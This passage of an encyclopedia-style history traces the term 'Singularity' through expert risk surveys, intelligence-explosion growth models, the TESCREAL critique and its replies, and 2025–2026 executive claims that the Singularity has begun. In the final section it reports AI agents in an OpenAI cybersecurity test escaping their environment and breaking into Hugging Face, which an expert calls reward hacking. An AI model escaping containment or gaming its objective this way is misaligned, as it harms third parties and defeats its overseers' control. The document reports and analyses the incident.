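| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 72% | 2042 |

In the 2024 round, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The mean was 18 percent. But Portfolio reported that 83 percent of respondents thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

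The survey also shows that wording strongly affects forecasts of something people have never seen, so answers to surveys of this kind should not be treated as accurate to within a decade. Respondents in 2024 gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave an even chance by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first, and the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

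Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Dietterich, who had signed the 2015 letter, received an invitation to the 2023 survey, read it and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Only 10 percent of those invited answered in 2024, and people who already worry about AI risk may be more likely to reply, although the $50 reward offered in 2023 would have attracted some who were not worried. People at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less.

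An open question produced a very different result. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, who named their concerns in their own words, only 3 percent mentioned existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or whole future. The two results are compatible, because a person can put the chance of disaster at 10 percent when asked and still worry about deepfakes from day to day. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI, and concluded that the language of existential risk had grown from "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into a mainstream way to think about AI.

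The technology site Cybernews ran the newest survey, a small one, from 1 to 9 October 2026. It questioned 103 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems in a repeating loop. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26 percent said that it already existed and another 21 percent expected it within two years. About 30 percent found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. More than half wanted to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. Sandle (2026) put that finding first in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, his November report for the news site Digital Journal.

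Even with a random sample, the 30 percent figure would be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Cybernews also asked different questions from AI Impacts, so the two surveys cannot establish a trend. Cybernews did at least ask after AI had begun to do a good deal of AI research, so the question was no longer hypothetical.

### Where "singularity" stayed a technical term

Economists could use the word "singularity" in its mathematical sense, so they never needed to rehabilitate it. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two kinds of growth explosion. In one, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In the other, a true singularity, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Economists can use this distinction to identify which assumptions produce runaway growth, and so which to check.

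Their main reason for doubt was that some essential tasks may resist automation. If a factory's machines become a thousand times faster but one step still needs a person, that step soon limits how fast the factory can produce. Two years earlier, William Nordhaus had tested whether the data showed an economic singularity approaching. Most of his tests, such as whether capital was replacing labour quickly enough, came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

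AI forecasters adopted a narrower phrase, "software-only singularity", for a version of the intelligence explosion in which AI progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of computer chips. This matters for AI risk because new chip factories take years to build, while new software can spread in an afternoon, so acceleration through software alone would leave much less time to react.

Whether AI progress accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI systems carry out all AI research. Doubling software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do, then has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. But ideas become harder to find, so efficiency depends on the total research done so far, and each doubling of that total takes twice as much work as the one before. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of the total more than doubles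 software efficiency.

Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research doubles. If the first doubling of research takes a year, and the AI systems work at a constant speed during that year, the next doublings go as follows.

| r | Efficiency multiplies by | Next three doublings take (years) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.74 | 1.15, 1.32, 1.52 | Growth slows |
| 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Steady exponential growth |
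| 1.2 | 2.30 | 0.87, 0.76, 0.66 | Infinite after 7.7 years |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Infinite after 2 years |

When r is 2, for instance, the second doubling needs twice the work but the AI systems do it four times as fast, so that doubling takes half a year. In reality, r would fall as software approached its physical limits. This is a version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis that people can try to measure.

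Estimates of r fall on both sides of the critical value. In 2024 Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated r at a little over 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish but above 1 for several other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They thought full automation of AI research would more likely than not compress at least three years of progress into one, but put the chance of compressing ten years into one at only about 20 percent.

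In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguished two ways that AI progress can speed up research. More capable AI can take over a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient AI can do more of the tasks it has already taken over. In his model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. His data suggest that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is on a "knife-edge", an image John Quiggin had used about Kurzweil's book 21 years earlier. The acceleration occurred in 49 percent of his simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency alone accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether it would occur.

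These models can easily be too optimistic about automation, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. If doubling the number of AI researchers raised research output by only 41 percent, because they had to wait for the same chips, r would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence (2026)* lists shortages of computing power and doubts about the growth assumptions among the main published objections to an intelligence explosion. The review also notes that an AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, and that critics often wrongly assume the case for AI risk depends on a single chain of events.

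Direct evidence is beginning to appear. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast on well-specified tests as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounted that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence and that one sceptic told readers the report "is missing too much". Anthropic was also adding chips throughout, so its progress does not test the software-only case. A single doubling of speed could be the start of a runaway or a one-time increase.

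The technical vocabulary has been changing too. Davidson wrote of a "software-only singularity" in 2023 but later preferred "software intelligence explosion", and Tadepalli uses a similar phrase. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites two older papers by the roboticist Hans Moravec that have "Vinge's technological singularity" in their titles.

### Why the subject rose

A better name probably helped the case for AI risk a little. Bostrom's reviewers at least had to address a book about superintelligence, and mainstream scientists could sign the 2015 letter. But critics who disliked the idea recognised it under any name, and the letter changed what scientists were asked to support as well as the wording.

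Bostrom's position at Oxford gave him a hearing that a self-taught researcher like Yudkowsky could not expect. Philosophers as prominent as Derek Parfit and Peter Singer took *Superintelligence* seriously. But his position doesn't explain why AI risk gained attention when it did. He had run his institute at Oxford since 2005, and the subject remained obscure for nine years.

Famous endorsers explain the timing better, though not fully. Musk tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates recommended the book. Both brought publicity, and Musk also brought money. But the Singularity Institute had already had Thiel's money and Kurzweil's fame without winning over AI researchers, so something must have made the newer endorsements more persuasive, or made such people willing to give them. Hawking's warning did not depend on the book, since he published it with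 Stuart Russell and two physicists two months before the book appeared.

Khatchadourian suggested that the book had drawn a strong response because AI had recently made "striking advances", and Selman gave the same reason for his colleagues' change of mind. The survey results mostly fit this explanation. AI Impacts asked about safety research in nearly the same words each time, so a new name in the question cannot explain why support rose from 49 to 68 percent between 2016 and 2022. In those years AI beat the best Go players, predicted the shapes of proteins and learned to write passable prose. Advocates were also active throughout, with more money than before, and the surveys cannot separate their influence from the effect of the advances in AI. The release of ChatGPT a few months after the 2022 survey brought the expected date of human-level AI forward by twelve years, but raised support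 for safety research by only two points.

Eric Horvitz's case is easier to interpret. The panel he chaired in 2009 was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in those words. In September 2026 he co-wrote Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The news site Axios covered the paper in Olson (2026), *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. The paper's title is only a "what if" question, and co-authors need not agree on how likely the explosion is. But the paper used the same term as the panel had 17 years earlier, and there was new evidence. According to GovAI, the policy research group that published a summary of the paper, AI systems were completing 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level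 supervision by August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

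## Critics who trace AI risk research to the Singularity movement, 2023–2026

By 2023 few people who warned about AI still spoke of the Singularity. A new group of critics argued that the movement had dropped the word but kept its beliefs, donors and many of its people. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once belonged to the circle they criticised, called what remained TESCREAL. *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, dates the term to 2023. The full argument appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024.

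In their paper, Gebru and Torres asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. They argued that seven related ideologies drive these companies.

| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond their biological limits |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can expand without limit, helped by free markets |
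| Singularitarianism | A Singularity is coming |
| Cosmism | Our descendants, many of them digital, should spread through space and remake the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, as the LessWrong community tries to |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in decisions made now |

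The third row contains an old confusion between the three senses of "Singularity". Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to the paper, combines accelerating progress, self-improving AI and change too fast to comprehend into one creed. It names Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as the creed's leading figures, although Yudkowsky had objected to Kurzweil's version for years.

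### People, money and eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) reports that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They argued that the seven TESCREAL ideologies share ancestors, members, discriminatory attitudes, influence over the technology industry, and a belief that AGI will bring either utopia or doom.

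The overlap in people is easy to document. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, and later influenced effective altruism and longtermism. Yudkowsky was also an Extropian before he co-founded the Singularity Institute and then LessWrong.

Funding also links the Singularity movement and effective altruism to AI companies. Thiel gave the Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million. Demis Hassabis secured Thiel's investment in DeepMind at Thiel's house in California, after the 2010 Singularity Summit. If the Summit helped DeepMind find its investor, then the Singularity Institute, the first AI risk organisation, helped start the AI race it came to fear. Thiel and Musk were among those who pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy later gave it $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its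 founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres regard modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose to enhance themselves rather than the state deciding who may reproduce.

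They also argued that the old attitudes survived. In 1996, leading members of the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence, and Bostrom sent the list a racist email. He apologised in 2023, but Grba complained in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that Bostrom had not withdrawn his central claim about race and intelligence. In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, among the risks to humanity's future. The Centre for Effective Altruism once tested a system for scoring people in which, according to a former effective altruist, anyone with an IQ of 100 lost points.

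Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design an adequate test for an AI system meant to do everything, because engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do and such a system has no defined job. Meta advertised its Galactica model in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more, but withdrew the public demonstration after three days because it was producing authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a definite purpose instead. They also think talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while harming people now. Workers in Kenya, for example, earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters.

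The argument about testing does not depend on the history. An engineer could make it without knowing about Galton, and Yudkowsky, whom the paper places at the centre of the bundle, also believes that nobody knows how to make such a system safe.

### From ideology to power

The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, brought similar criticism to a wider audience in *More Everything Forever* (2025) and added arguments from physics. He treats the Singularity, digital immortality and cities in space as parts of one hope that technology will free people from every limit. He argues that much of this is implausible and that growth has to stop somewhere. These are good arguments against endless exponential growth and colonies on Mars, but weaker ones against AI risk, which requires machines more capable than people, not limitless growth.

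Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, found a "techno-utopian complex" of transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism in existential risk studies, the academic field that Bostrom helped to establish. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being across all of space and time. Grba's best evidence is Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", even if no one dies. Under this definition, a million years of fair and sustainable human life without much new technology would be a catastrophe, which makes sense only to someone who already shares the transhumanist hope.

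Grba is less reliable on *Superintelligence*. He says Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would come about, but O'Sullivan, another hostile critic, notes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that Bostrom's book categorizes different routes to one. Grba also objects that no program would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom argues that a program might seek power as a means to some other purpose.

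AlgorithmWatch campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. In its 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp criticised longtermists for multiplying guesses about the probability of extinction by enormous numbers of future people. Bostrom once estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, cutting the chance of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than a hundred million times the present world population. No hospital could save that many lives, but nobody can estimate a probability to forty decimal places. Müller and Spielkamp added that human rights do not fit into such calculations, so a method that looks neutral favours one moral theory.

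They also said that AGI's supporters treat its arrival as a fact to plan around, even though whether to build it is a political choice. They take long-term risks seriously but criticize effective altruism and longtermism. They never mention the Singularity movement, so their criticism does not depend on whether Gebru and Torres had the history right.

In a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, traces a line from the Singularity Institute through Bostrom and effective altruism to the heads of AI companies. He wrongly places the institute in the 1980s and 1990s, although it began in 2000, and reads self-improving machines into Ulam's recollection of von Neumann, which does not mention machines. He grants that people around the institute clarified questions of control and long-term risk, which later helped more practical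 work on safety.

O'Sullivan adds that a company leader benefits from warning that AGI could end humanity and that less careful rivals will build it anyway, because the warning is an argument for more money, more speed and less interference. O'Sullivan's example is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. "It was never about saving humanity; it was about profit," O'Sullivan wrote.

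That conclusion partly conflicts with Gebru and Torres's. They hold that ideologies drive the race to AGI, whereas in O'Sullivan's example the ideology gave way as soon as it threatened the business. Both views can be partly right, since belief may have led people to start companies that now continue for profit. But the more the race depends on profit, the less the ideas on a 1996 mailing list can explain it.

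### The replies

The simplest reply to these critics is that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who promoted eugenics, also introduced correlation and regression, and statisticians still use both. Whether a very capable AI would escape human control depends on how such systems behave, not on who first raised the question.

Brennan made a version of this argument in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan argues that someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI, while someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. On this view the disagreement is about facts, and the philosophy hardly matters. Brennan overstates the point, because although the odds of catastrophe have to be considered first, two people who agree on them can still disagree about how much future generations count.

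Brennan also objected that the bundle groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Gebru and Torres also place in the bundle, believes that delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* offers an answer, tracing the two camps to "common origins". DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's judgement that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

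Brennan partly agreed. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech, and an outsider to Silicon Valley may notice that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect a very strange future in which AI matters enormously. The acronym is useful for pointing out this shared background, but it is a mistake to infer a shared creed from it, since plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Gebru and Torres do say that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views. Even so, *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of what people mean by AGI, warned that critics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

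For policy, whether people want to stop or accelerate AI matters more than whether they share a vision of the distant future. Brennan pointed out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is on the most important practical question.

Brennan answered the charge about enormous numbers of future people by saying that hardly anyone rearranges their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. People who worry about AI mostly think the danger is likely and near. A 5 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, would be alarming even if only the eight billion people now alive counted. But some people did make the argument from tiny probabilities, and Karnofsky had long seen it as his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters.

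Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known person to have come to AI risk from outside the Singularity movement. He made his name in neural networks at the University of Toronto and joined Google in 2013. In May 2023 he left Google over his fears about AI and signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that he was then the most cited researcher in computer science. His case is hard to explain with the theory that people pick up a belief in AI risk from transhumanists.

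A critic could reply that Hinton may have picked up the movement's arguments without joining it, and that Open Philanthropy had given more than $5 million to the organisation behind the statement. Hinton has also said that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed". These points affect how much weight his opinion deserves, but he understood the technology as well as anyone, and his career gave him many reasons to think well of it.

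### What origins can show

A better version of the criticism treats the field's origins as grounds for scrutiny rather than as a refutation. The people who start a field choose its first questions, pay its first researchers and bring assumptions they may not notice. If they all came from one small movement, outsiders have reason to check what it left out.

The evidence on funding is strong. By Grba's count, Open Philanthropy spent about $412 million on grants for AI risk research between 2012 and 2024. Müller and Spielkamp describe how one of its fellowships placed an adviser with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. People close to effective altruism therefore had a large influence on who could afford to study AI risk, and some influence on who advised politicians about it.

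It is harder to show that the money distorted the work. A donor who believes in a danger will pay people to study it whether or not the danger is real, and for years hardly anyone else would pay. Evidence of distortion would be good proposals that funders rejected for their viewpoint, or results that researchers withheld, and a list of payments contains neither. Such lists can also mislead. For example, Globaia's list puts the grant to the Center for AI Safety under xAI, Musk's company, because the center's director advises xAI.

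Critics often add that concern about extinction draws attention away from people whom AI harms today. O'Sullivan asserts this repeatedly and gives many examples of present harm, but none of a remedy that failed because politicians were busy with superintelligence. This claim is about how people divide their attention, and researchers have since tested it by experiment.

The critics are at least partly right about the choice of questions. O'Sullivan complains that "alignment", the problem of making AI do what people want, assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical, not political. This fairly describes MIRI after 2013, when it concentrated on mathematics and mostly left the question of who should control AI to others. The agenda has widened since. Müller and Spielkamp themselves cite a 2025 paper by two longtermists, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, that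 lists AI-enabled autocracy as a major challenge, though they found nothing in it about environmental damage.

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, made the most precise argument about hidden assumptions. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about when AI would arrive and relied on surveys of experts instead. But only 31 percent of the people invited to the more recent survey replied, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. Fisher and Severini think it likely that Singularity enthusiasts were overrepresented and that the surveys therefore reported the beliefs Bostrom had rejected as expert opinion.

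This is plausible, and later surveys provide a rough check. Bostrom concluded from his surveys that human-level AI was likely by the middle of the century. In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group, which gave an even chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2061. The questions differed, but the comparison suggests that any bias in Bostrom's sample moved the date by perhaps a decade or two and did not create the expectation that such machines would arrive this century.

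The Asilomar panel of leading AI researchers was openly sceptical of the Singularity in 2009. This is evidence against one reply Fisher and Severini could make, that Singularity thinking had spread through the whole AI community. That reply would also mean that no survey could count against their theory, because agreement from people outside the movement would be treated only as a sign of the movement's influence.

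Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched for unexamined assumptions more systematically. They narrowed 233 search results from two academic databases to 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none discussed what a runaway AI would need from the rest of the world, such as chips, investment, data centres and political support. Most just described AI as becoming steadily more capable. One exception was a paper by David Thorstad, who argued that growth in AI would run into physical limits and rising research costs.

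This gap is real, but only in journal articles. Much of the best work on AI risk appears elsewhere, including models by Epoch AI, Forethought and others that estimate how much research costs or a shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion. Bareis and colleagues suspect that the gap reflects a shortage of authors from the humanities and social sciences, and they do not trace it to the Singularity movement.

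Another of their findings counts against the argument from origins. A considerable share of the papers assumed that an AI would become dangerous when it became conscious or self-aware, an assumption that Bareis and colleagues rightly call speculative. The Singularity Institute's case did not need it, because an AI can be indifferent to people without being conscious, and academics would have done better to follow that reasoning more closely.

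The evidence for a link to eugenics is uneven. Huxley's role, the mailing-list messages and Bostrom's remarks about "dysgenic pressures" are on record, and they are good reasons to watch how people in this circle talk about intelligence. There is much less evidence that eugenic ideals explain why companies are trying to build AGI. The researchers who founded the field of AI proposed machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities" in 1955, two years before Huxley popularised "transhumanism" and decades before anyone organised a movement around it. Curiosity, prestige and the prospect of enormous profits would explain the effort without eugenics.

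### The institute's past and a new book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that nobody can reliably give a superintelligence the intended goals, so building one with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Becker reviewed the book in *The Atlantic* under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". The charge in the headline, much like O'Sullivan's, is about whom such warnings serve today.

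Critics have a stronger objection based on the institute's past. Yudkowsky missed his original target date for the Singularity and abandoned his early confidence that a superintelligence would be ethical. Globaia notes that he also once predicted the Singularity for 2025, the year the book came out. Readers therefore have good reason to discount his dates and some reason to discount his certainty.

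Yudkowsky's record is less useful to critics for judging the argument itself. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional with no date, and a reviewer who rejects it has to explain why people could control a superintelligent machine or why nobody will be able to build one. His record also counts against the idea that he simply inherited his pessimism from the Singularity movement, because in 2000 he and the movement's other organisers wanted the Singularity to come as soon as possible.

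## Company leaders say the Singularity has begun, 2025–2026

MIRI dropped the word "Singularity" in 2013 and Bostrom dropped it in 2014, but the heads of AI companies revived it in 2025 and 2026. Most of them said the Singularity had already started, whereas earlier writers had argued about when it would come.

Sam Altman of OpenAI made the claim in June 2025 in a blog essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, which opens with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, and the phrase had come to stand for Vinge's unpredictable future. Altman nevertheless made predictions, including that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He described progress as "one smooth curve" and wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", which fits the sense of the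 word linked to Kurzweil, accelerating change.

As evidence, Altman mentioned scientists who said AI had made them two or three times more productive. He gave most weight to the use of AI in AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He conceded it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help. His point about AI research begins an argument for an intelligence explosion, so his short essay mixes all three senses of the word, much as Vinge's 1993 talk did. Fortune (2025) mixed them further by explaining Altman's "event horizon" as the point where AI begins to improve itself.

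### From "foothills" to a magazine cover

Elon Musk wrote in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity". Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had spoken at the Singularity Summit in 2010, was more careful. Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* reports that he closed the main presentation at Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Other reports date the remark to the following day or place it on a Stanford podcast. He may have repeated it, but Semafor interviewed him about it a few hours after he left the stage. NDTV's *Google's AI Boss Hints Bots May Surpass Human Intelligence Soon* quotes a longer version, in which he predicted how the present will look later, saying "I think we will realise" that this is where we are standing.

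As evidence, Hassabis told Semafor that AI agents were starting to be useful, coding was "starting to work properly" and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. He also said that, to him, the singularity "means the era that we're in", a definition that makes the claim that it has begun true automatically. He was more specific in a conversation at the same conference, which La Gaceta reported in *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis*. He did not expect the world to wake up one day to superintelligence, but he thought nobody could predict with certainty what would follow AGI. This view is close to Vinge's idea of an event horizon, with the world approaching it gradually.

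He also proposed testing for AGI by training a model only on what people knew in 1901 and seeing whether it can make the discoveries Einstein published in 1905, such as special relativity. Unlike the claim that humanity is in the foothills, a claim that a model has passed this test could be proved wrong.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the word that spring in a lecture at Oxford, where he asked how to come to terms with "living through the singularity". He published the text in his newsletter as *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). Clark meant an intelligence explosion that was close but had not arrived, and he predicted that AI systems would be able to design their own successors by December 2028. He cited a graph that combines more than 40 tests of AI, as well as changes at Anthropic. When he returned from several months of paternity leave, some colleagues had stopped writing code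 and were only managing and checking the work of AI models.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The next day, Musk replied to a post about this and other recent advances with "We are in the Singularity". Several reports describe this as agreement with Altman, but the podcast on which Altman made his best-known remark came out on 25 July, three days after Musk's post. About a week after that post, Musk gave a reason, quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026): "AI is already superhuman at many things." Being superhuman at many things is a poor test of whether the Singularity has begun in any of the three senses, since a pocket calculator is already superhuman at arithmetic.

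"We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast. "This is the moment." He thought it would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". He recalled that a decade earlier he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it. He did not define "singularity" in the quoted remarks, and the evidence that it had begun came from the journalists. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to think Altman might be right.

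Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in a letter that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", according to *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 19 August 2026). Patrick Collison had opened a conference on 29 April by calling the date "day 119 of the singularity", according to The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026).

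Stripe used "Singularity" to mean an economic turning point, which is closest to the sense of accelerating change. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reported that from January the number of companies formed through Stripe's incorporation service more than doubled, that new sign-ups rose 50 percent in a year, and that the typical new customer was earning 50 percent more than the previous year's new customers had at the same stage. Some of this could be only because Stripe was winning customers from its rivals. But an analysis of US census data also found 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat.

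These figures suggest that AI has made it easier to run a business alone, but they are little evidence of whether machines are becoming more intelligent than people or redesigning themselves. The Collisons described the word "Singularity" as "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". They also had a commercial interest in the claim, since the letter went out as Stripe confirmed that it was buying OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to different AI models. The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* gives reported prices of $7.5 billion and more than $8 billion. Investors may accept such a price more easily if they believe that the Singularity has begun.

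In October, Clark told the International Monetary Fund that the Singularity had begun that year. He attributed to Vinge a definition in which AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up. This is milder than the definition in Vinge's 1993 talk, which made superhuman minds the essence of the event. Some evidence supports the milder version. That same month, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers written by an AI model, on more than 370 open problems. Mathematicians expected to need months or years to work through the proofs, though few other fields have seen anything comparable.

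Kahn's article was *Fortune*'s cover story in November. Fifteen years earlier, a *Time* cover had presented the Singularity as the year when death would end. Kahn wrote about business and science instead, and concluded that whether the Singularity had arrived "may be a matter of interpretation", but that the acceleration was beyond dispute.

Explanations of the word for the public were less careful. In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam wrote that Good "described singularity in 1965", although Good's term was "intelligence explosion". Shivam also listed Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, among those who had used the word, but the Huang statement he cited, from a podcast on 23 March, was that AGI had effectively arrived. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Huang dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". The two views are consistent, since a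 machine could match people at most tasks without setting off an intelligence explosion.

### What researchers answered

Reporters asked researchers whether Altman was right. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied, "No, and nor does Altman," meaning that Altman didn't believe it either. Shivam reports that Russell was answering *Business Insider*, while TechCentral (2026) names *Forbes*; *Business Insider* is more likely, because The Week also credits it with Nick Bostrom's answer from the same group of replies. Russell pointed out that only a month earlier Altman had said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If an intelligence explosion requires AI to do most of the work of improving AI, it had not yet begun by Altman's timetable.

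Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Bostrom compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon without noticing. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems do not keep learning as they work. He likened them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered no for the same reason, and added that AI could not yet make itself smarter. That is true of a single model, but a model can help build a more capable successor.

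Shivam reports that James Barrat, who has written books on the dangers of AI, was the only person *Business Insider* asked who agreed with Altman. Barrat thought the Hugging Face break-in showed that AI had already "slipped from our control". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told *Fortune* that the agents had been "reward hacking", which means finding an unintended way to raise a score. They never gave up the objective people had set them. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, likewise thought that a real singularity would involve AI "setting its own goals", and that this had not happened.

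Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jackson were right about the agents' goals, but the agents' behaviour was still a small example of the indifference that the Singularity Institute had warned about, whether or not anyone calls it the singularity. Nobody stopped the agents promptly either. According to TechCentral, OpenAI identified the intruder as its own only some days after Hugging Face reported the attack.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the company leaders had defined the word. He went through possible definitions and argued that none had been met. People had not merged with computers, as Kurzweil expected. They could still see some way into the future and switch the machines off if they wanted to. Employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly rehiring. Of ten difficult tasks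 he had once listed for a bet about AGI, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, he thought AI could do two at most. He wrote this before OpenAI released its mathematical papers in October. He thought Hassabis's claim about "foothills" was safer.

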